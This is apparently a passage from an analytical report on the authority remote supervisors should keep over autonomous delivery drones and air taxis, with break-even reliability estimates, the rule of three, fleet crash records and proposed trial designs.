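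Europe's evidence comes from a study of airliners flown with smaller crews, which EASA commissioned and the Dutch laboratory NLR led and completed in 2025. One option was to let a single pilot fly during the cruise while the other rested. The researchers concluded that, with current cockpits, this could not be sufficiently shown to be as safe as having two pilots on duty. The lone pilot might fall ill or fall asleep, the resting pilot would be groggy if woken in an emergency, and neither would be checking the other's work.

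Pilots' unions, including the Air Line Pilots Association and the European Cockpit Association, had campaigned against smaller crews for similar reasons. They argue that two pilots catch each other's mistakes and share the work when something goes wrong, and that manufacturers and airlines want to remove one mainly to save money. The unions have jobs to protect, so both sides have a financial interest. The European study supports the unions' safety argument regardless of their motives.

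Neither the study nor the unions' case settles what to do with an aircraft designed to fly itself. The designers of today's airliners divided the work between two people, so removing one leaves tasks undone. The study also compared one pilot with two, rather than software with and without a supervisor. An illness that would endanger a single-pilot airliner might not affect an aircraft that was already flying itself.

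Some of the findings could still apply to supervisors on the ground. A supervisor who has had nothing to do for hours may need time to understand a sudden problem, much like a pilot who has just woken up. If one person supervises three air taxis and falls ill, all three lose their supervisor. This matters only if the aircraft depend on that person, in which case the company needs a second supervisor ready to take over.

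### Simple commands can still be dangerous

Boeing and Wing have both removed the stick and left the flying to the aircraft. Their documents are good evidence of what they built or plan to build, but a company's choice of controls does not prove that those controls are safe.

The number of aircraft per supervisor also limits what the supervisor can do. In a notice on Wing's Hummingbird drone, the FAA (2024) described a plan for up to 20 drones per pilot. A pilot who divided their attention equally would have three minutes an hour for each drone. With 100 drones, the highest figure Wing has given, it would be 36 seconds. Nobody can follow a flight closely with so little time for each, so the pilot depends on the system to identify which drone needs help, whatever powers the rules allow. The supervisor of three air taxis would have 20 minutes an hour for each.

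Removing the control stick prevents clumsy steering, but it would not have prevented several of the accidents described earlier. The Watchkeeper crews had no stick, yet one crew cut the engine of a climbing drone with a single command, and two others selected an override that switched off every automatic abort. At Überlingen, the fatal action was a descent, and an altitude change is one of the simple commands that Part 108 would allow. Replacing the stick with a touchscreen makes commands less safe than having the aircraft check them against terrain, traffic and battery charge and reject those that fail.

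US law already has a requirement closer to this for light-sport aircraft, which are small aircraft with a pilot on board. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Special requirements for light-sport category aircraft with simplified flight controls*, a manufacturer may label an aircraft as having simplified flight controls only if it automates its flight path and power. The pilot can intervene, but not through conventional flight controls. The design must prevent loss of control "under likely circumstances, regardless of pilot input", and must let the pilot quickly and safely end or change the flight. It must also guard against accidental use of these functions.

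Each condition affects a different part of the break-even calculation. Protection against loss of control lowers the harm from a mistaken intervention. The guard against accidental activation lowers the number of mistaken interventions, and the power to end or change the flight still allows some rescues. The phrase "under likely circumstances" excludes unlikely ones, where a supervisor is most valuable. Preventing loss of control also doesn't prevent every bad decision, since an aircraft can fly steadily toward a landing site that it lacks the battery to reach.

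Boeing's design has a similar gap. Its supervisor can override an emergency procedure that the software has begun. This might do little harm if the aircraft checked the supervisor's alternative first, but if it simply abandoned the procedure, the supervisor could repeat the Watchkeeper crews' mistake of disabling a protection without understanding why it had acted.

### Four levels of authority

An aircraft might let its supervisor fly it by hand, choose among commands that it checks, or act only when prompted, or it might allow no intervention after takeoff. The table compares these designs across ten million flights. All the figures are invented, based on the assumption that a supervisor with more authority can save more flights but also does more damage when mistaken.

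| Supervisor's authority | Rescue rate | Mistaken interventions | Accidents per mistake | Accidents if the aircraft alone fails once in 10,000 flights | Once in a million | Once in 5 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full manual override | 50% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 600 | 105 | 101 |
| Limited intervention | 30% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 701 | 8 | 2.4 |
| Only on request | 10% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 9.1 | 1.9 |
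| None in flight | 0% | None | None | 1,000 | 10 | 2 |

With these figures, full override is the safest design until the aircraft fails less than about once in 20,000 flights. Limited intervention is then the safest until the failure rate falls to about one in 2.2 million flights, followed by intervention on request until it falls to one in 10 million. The supervisor should therefore lose powers in stages, and should lose the most dangerous ones long before the role itself is removed.

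The order depends on the assumption that more authority saves more flights. If most rescues are diversions, a supervisor whose commands are checked might save as many flights as one who can fly the aircraft directly, and full override would never be the best choice. Limited intervention would save far fewer flights than full override if most rescues require someone to fly the aircraft despite a software fault, as the first Lion Air crew did.

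Full override is the only one of the four designs that lets a person replace the flight software completely. This allows the supervisor to handle failures nobody has imagined, if they understand the failure in time and have the skill to fly the aircraft. Mistaken interventions are also most dangerous under this design, because poor steering over a delayed radio link can destroy a healthy aircraft. Full override doesn't help when a failure cuts the link or unfolds faster than the supervisor can respond.

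Limiting supervisors to a list of commands that software checks reduces the harm from each mistake, because a needless diversion to a suitable landing site usually ends in a safe landing. It may not reduce the number of mistakes, and could even increase it if supervisors regard the commands as harmless. It fails when the only safe action is missing from the list, as landing on the Hudson River might have been for Flight 1549. It can also fail when the checking software has the same fault as the software flying the aircraft. For example, if a drone's software wrongly registered that it had landed, it might reject a command to climb. Engineers could give the checking software its own sensors, or let supervisors overrule a rejection after seeing the reason for it, but the second option would bring back some of the danger of full override.

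If supervisors can act only on request, they can't interfere with most safe flights, so mistaken interventions should be much rarer. A request also makes the supervisor's judgement more useful, as an alarm does. The wrong answer about the school bus in Austin shows that such a system can still turn a correct decision into a mistake, particularly if it requests help when it could safely wait. It also doesn't cover failures that the aircraft fails to detect. Nothing would have prompted the Watchkeeper that registered a touchdown while hundreds of feet up to request help. A second way to alert the supervisor could cover some of these failures, for example by letting ground staff report a blocked landing pad.

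Supervisors who cannot intervene in flight can neither cause accidents nor prevent them. Before removing intervention, engineers must automate every task that the design had left to a person, such as the UPS pilot's response to a red collision alert. The automation would still not cover failures that the designers missed, including ones that are obvious to somebody on the ground. People could still keep the rest of the fleet from taking off after the first sign of a shared fault. That would be too late for the aircraft that revealed the fault, but a needless grounding delays parcels or passengers without endangering aircraft in flight.

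## Estimating the break-even reliability from operating data

The comparison of four levels of authority used invented figures because no operator or regulator appears to have published a measured rescue rate, mistaken intervention rate or harm per mistake for people who supervise aircraft from the ground. Nobody can yet say what the break-even failure rate is for any real aircraft, but some values are more plausible than others.

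### Which thresholds are plausible

In the break-even formula, f and c appear only as the product fc, which is the probability that the supervisor turns a safe flight into an accident. When fc is small, the break-even rate is close to fc divided by r. The table gives the break-even rate for three rescue rates and four values of fc, with an example of how each value of fc could arise.

| fc | Example | r = 0.9 (guess) | r = 0.5 (plausible) | r = 0.1 (plausible) | Support for this fc |
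|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | A mistake on 1 flight in 10,000, and 1 mistake in 10 causes an accident | 1 in 90,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Plausible only with dangerous commands |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000, and 1 in 100 | 1 in 900,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 100,000 | Plausible |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000, and 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 9 million | 1 in 5 million | 1 in a million | Plausible if the aircraft checks commands |
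| 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100,000, and 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 90 million | 1 in 50 million | 1 in 10 million | Guess |

A rescue rate of 0.5 is close to the 63% of contacts that Waymo's test drivers apparently prevented, although those drivers had a steering wheel and a direct view of the road. A rate of 0.1 is plausible if most of the remaining accidents are collisions with things like cables, which a supervisor watching many drones would rarely see in time. No measurement supports 0.9 for a supervisor on the ground.

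Airline records suggest a rough ceiling for fc. Analysts attribute 310 airliner accidents to people, or about 1.3 per million departures, and a supervisor who seldom intervenes and cannot steer should cause fewer. But fc could be higher where a single command can destroy the aircraft, as with Watchkeeper's engine cut.

If r is between 0.1 and 0.5, and fc is between one in 10 million and one in a million, the break-even rate is between one accident in 5 million flights and one in 100,000, a 50-fold range. Most of that range comes from fc, for which the evidence is also weaker.

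### The rule of three

An operator also needs to know whether its aircraft is above or below the threshold. Suppose a fleet completes n flights without an accident. If every flight has the same independent probability p of an accident, the chance of such a run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest accident rate that is still reasonably compatible with the run is the one that would give it a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

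If n flights pass without an accident, the accident rate per flight is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

A fleet needs about 1.5 million accident-free flights to show that its accident rate is below 2 per million flights, the break-even rate in the first worked example. If it has one accident, it needs about 2.4 million flights in total. A fleet whose true rate is exactly 2 per million has a 5% chance of completing 1.5 million flights without an accident, while a fleet ten times safer has a 74% chance.

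Government trials have been much smaller than this. Participants in the first phase of BEYOND, an FAA programme for testing advanced drone operations with local partners, made more than 70,000 flights, according to ExecutiveGov. If there had been no accidents, those flights would have shown that the accident rate was below about 4 in 100,000, which is 20 times the break-even rate in the example. Just over 48,000 of the flights went beyond the pilot's line of sight, and those alone would give an upper limit of about 6 in 100,000.

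### Flights and accidents of delivery fleets

Commercial fleets have flown far more, but official figures are limited. The FAA's *Drone Normalization* (2026), the agency's strategy for the rest of the decade, gives no totals for flights, accidents or interventions. The flight totals below come from the companies, including Zipline (2026) and Wing. The accident data come from DroneXL's *Drone Delivery Tracker* (2026), which draws on public records, local news and video.

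| Company | Flights or deliveries claimed | US events listed |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Over 70,000 flights by August 2026, period not stated; hundreds of thousands of packages in 2026 by November | Four crashes in service, involving five drones; three precautionary or emergency landings |
| Wing | Over 1 million deliveries worldwide | One crash |
| Zipline | Over 2.5 million deliveries worldwide since 2016 | Two parachute landings |

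DroneXL declines to calculate accident rates from these figures because the flight and accident counts cover different periods and places. Its list also has gaps. The overview page still shows no incidents for Wing, although DroneXL's *Wing* (2026) lists a drone that crashed and burned in Kemah, Texas, in March 2026.

Investigators do not cover every event either. In October 2025, two Amazon drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, minutes apart. The NTSB's *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N579PA* (2025) records substantial damage to one drone but classes the event as an incident. The following month, an Amazon drone clipped an internet cable in Waco, Texas. The NTSB called this a "non-action event" and would not investigate it, according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*.

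The FAA told WXYZ, a Detroit television station, that drone operators must report serious injuries and damage above $500 to property other than the drone (*Amazon delivery drone crashes into Huntington Woods neighborhood after hitting fiber-optic cable*). A drone that fell into an empty field could be destroyed without meeting either condition.

Companies can also define accidents differently. Zipline says it has made 2.5 million deliveries without a serious injury. If so, the rule of three puts the rate of serious injuries below about 1.2 per million deliveries. Logistics Update Africa's *Zipline's 13X growth fuels US expansion, new hires* makes the broader claim that Zipline has had no "safety incident" at all, which is true only if parachute landings don't count as incidents. DroneXL reports that Zipline considers these landings rare and says they work as designed.

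Amazon's crash rate for 2026 can be estimated only roughly. Mint's *FAA launches probe after Amazon delivery drone strikes Michigan home garage* reports the company's claim that it has delivered hundreds of thousands of packages this year. DroneXL's *Amazon Prime Air* (2026) lists two crashes in service over the same period, one into an apartment building in Richardson, Texas, and one after a drone struck a fibre-optic cable in Huntington Woods, Michigan. If "hundreds of thousands" means between 200,000 and 900,000, Amazon had between 2 and 10 known crashes per million deliveries. With only two crashes, the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower, and any unreported crashes would raise it.

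### Separating the aircraft from its supervisor

People monitored these flights, so the rates measure the aircraft and the supervisor together, not the unsupervised failure rate. A pilot monitors Amazon's drones, and trained staff monitor Zipline's flights from a remote operations centre. Slides that Zipline (2026) presented to ICAO list an approval for one pilot to oversee 100 aircraft.

Suppose a fleet has two accidents per million flights. Its drones might fail four times per million flights, with supervisors preventing half of the accidents and causing none. Or the drones might fail once per 10 million flights, with supervisors causing nearly all of the accidents. If the company removed its supervisors, accidents would double in the first case and fall by 95% in the second.

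The fleet's record does set an upper limit on fc, because supervisors can't cause more accidents than the fleet has. If fc were one in 100,000, supervisors would cause about ten accidents in a million flights. A complete record with only one accident in a million flights would therefore rule out the top row of the break-even table for that fleet. If its supervisors also saved half of the failing flights, the break-even rate would be below about one in 100,000, at 95% confidence.

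Individual crashes offer some hints about r. The drone in Huntington Woods hit the cable while climbing away from a delivery, so its supervisor would have had only seconds to notice a thin line above a back garden. Michael Healander, whose company helps coordinate drone traffic, told WXYZ that better onboard detection might prevent similar crashes.

Supervisors had a better chance with the crane in Tolleson. One of the drones left the delivery centre at 9:47:24, and its data ended at 9:49:03, about 150 feet from the crane, according to the NTSB's preliminary report as quoted by Unmanned Airspace. That left less than two minutes to spot the crane, but a supervisor who understood why the first drone had disappeared might have been able to divert the second.

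### What testing can prove

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli argued that no practical amount of testing could prove software safe enough for life-critical uses such as controlling aircraft. They took the usual requirement to be a failure probability between one in 10 million and one in a billion for operations lasting one to ten hours.

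One way to estimate a system's reliability is to run it and wait for it to fail. If it has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing in ten hours, it fails on average once in 10 billion hours. Ten copies running continuously would take about 114,000 years to produce one failure, and 10,000 copies would take about 114 years.

Engineers could instead fix each fault as they find it and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. At that pace, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years of testing.

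A third approach is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and let the versions vote. If the versions fail independently, two will almost never fail together. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, they found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Proving that shared failures are rare enough takes as much testing as proving that a single program is reliable enough.

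Some of the break-even rates in the table are high enough to test. A drone that crashes on two in a million ten-minute flights crashes about once every 80,000 hours, which Butler and Finelli would call moderate reliability. Showing that a drone's crash rate is below that level takes about 1.5 million flights. Amazon says it makes nearly 6,000 flights a day, so it could complete them in just over eight months. At that pace, showing a rate below one in 50 million would take 68 years. An air taxi company with 1,000 flights a day would need four years to show even a rate below two in a million.

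Other researchers differ on how well engineers can measure software reliability. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that only "relatively modest" levels of reliability can be justified scientifically. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that measurement is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

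Choosing a landing site might be easier to test than keeping the aircraft stable. Butler and Finelli calculate that testing is much quicker if a program receives few inputs and a computer can run it faster than real time. Flight-control software receives at least ten inputs a second, but an aircraft may choose a landing site only once or twice per flight, so a simulator could run through millions of choices. The results would still cover only the situations the simulator's designers had included.

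### Software updates and new environments

The rule of three also assumes that the accident rate stays constant, but companies keep changing their aircraft. In September 2026, Zipline's co-founder said that a software update had changed its drones' flight paths and shortened the median flight by 48 seconds, with no change in hardware. The drones now land with more charge left, which probably makes them safer, but earlier flights are weaker evidence about the new paths. If a company makes a million flights a year and updates its software every three months, each version completes only 250,000 flights. If a version had no accidents, the rule would put its accident rate below 12 per million flights.

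Old records can also make an aircraft look worse than it is. OPB's *Amazon drone deliveries nearly ready for prime time* (2022) reports that Amazon's drones crashed in testing almost every month between May 2021 and February 2022. Amazon replied that the crashes involved a model it had since retired. This is a reasonable defence, but by the same logic the company should not count the old model's safe flights as evidence for the new one.

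A new environment can expose failures that earlier flights did not. During Zipline's first 100 flights in Rwanda, motors failed much more often than US testing had predicted, and several aircraft landed by parachute, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Zipline Emphasizes Safety With Its Delivery Drones in Preparation for U.S. Operations*. Likewise, a safe record over Texas suburbs may be a poor predictor of safety in a snowy city.

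### Replaying logged interventions

To measure f, r and c separately, a company could log every intervention and replay each one to estimate what would have happened without it. The log would need to include the command, its timing, what was on the supervisor's screen and the aircraft's own plan.

Supervisors would also have to record decisions not to intervene, because a log of commands alone would miss them. At a 2024 drone show in Orlando, a pilot continued the performance after losing control of 43 drones, and one of them seriously injured a seven-year-old boy. FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026) reports that the pilot told investigators that intervening could have created more hazards.

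Replays would measure f fairly quickly. If supervisors make one mistaken intervention in 10,000 flights, a million flights would contain about 100, enough to estimate f to within about 20%. But showing that fewer than one mistake in 1,000 causes an accident would take 3,000 harmless mistakes, or 30 million flights. If the aircraft fails once in a million flights and supervisors save half of the flights where it fails, rescues would be even rarer than mistakes, at one in two million flights.

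Replays could also make rescues look like errors. If a supervisor turned a drone away from a crane that its sensors missed, the crane would be missing from the recorded data too. The simulated drone would fly on safely, and the analyst would conclude that the supervisor had intervened needlessly. Independent maps or cameras on the ground would reduce this bias.

### Unannounced simulated failures

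A company could measure r much faster by adding simulated aircraft to the supervisor's screen and making some of them fail without warning. About 100 failures would be enough to estimate r to within ten percentage points. Simulated flights that look odd but are safe would help measure f.

However, these drills would change what supervisors expect. A supervisor who oversees 10,000 flights a year and has one drill a month would see a failure about once in 800 flights, over 1,000 times as often as on an aircraft that fails once in a million flights. The supervisor would probably watch more closely and intervene more readily, so the drills would overstate both r and f. Holding one drill a year would reduce this bias, but a company would then need 100 supervisors to collect 100 results in a year. It could instead make frequent drills permanent, so that its supervisors behaved the same way after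 the study as during it.

Deliberately causing failures on real aircraft can produce surprises that designers might not think to simulate. When Zipline tested how a drone coped with losing a motor, the drone struggled much more than usual to compensate, failed to dock and landed by parachute. The remote pilot alerted the ground team, but the aircraft handled the emergency itself. Such tests are more realistic than simulations, but companies will run fewer of them because each one puts an aircraft at risk.

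### Flights during lost links

An aircraft that loses its radio link flies without a supervisor, so accidents during lost links might provide an estimate of p, though a biased one because links do not fail at random. Storms and electrical faults can both cut the link and endanger the aircraft, which would make the estimate too high. The software may also switch to a special procedure, such as landing at the nearest safe zone, which could be safer or more dangerous than continuing the flight.

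Long outages may also be too rare to provide enough data. If one flight in 1,000 lost its link for most of the journey, a fleet would have to make 1.5 billion flights to collect data on 1.5 million without a supervisor. A company could collect this data faster by blocking supervisors' commands on randomly chosen flights while the aircraft followed their normal plans. Choosing the flights at random would also remove the bias from storms and faults.

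### Staged trials with restricted authority

The most direct test is to assign flights at random to supervisors with different powers and compare the accident rates. A company could start with small cargo drones over empty land and first remove the commands that can do the most damage. Without random assignment, managers could give the restricted supervisors easier routes or flights in better weather, which would make removing powers look safer than it is.

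Even a randomized trial could understate the effect of supervision. The company would have to let supervisors with restricted powers intervene in some cases, such as to prevent an obvious crash into a school, and each exception would make the groups more alike. Supervisors would also know which powers they had, and might watch less closely if they could do little.

Such a trial would need about 24 million flights in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between one and two accidents per million flights. Zipline made a million deliveries in the past year, and at that rate it would need about 47 years to complete the flights for both groups.

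Researchers could shorten the trial by counting events that are more frequent than accidents, such as landings with too little battery left. These events would have to predict accidents equally well in both groups, which is doubtful. A supervisor who orders many needless diversions might cause dozens of low-battery landings but no crashes, and one who disables a protection might cause a crash without any low-battery landings beforehand.
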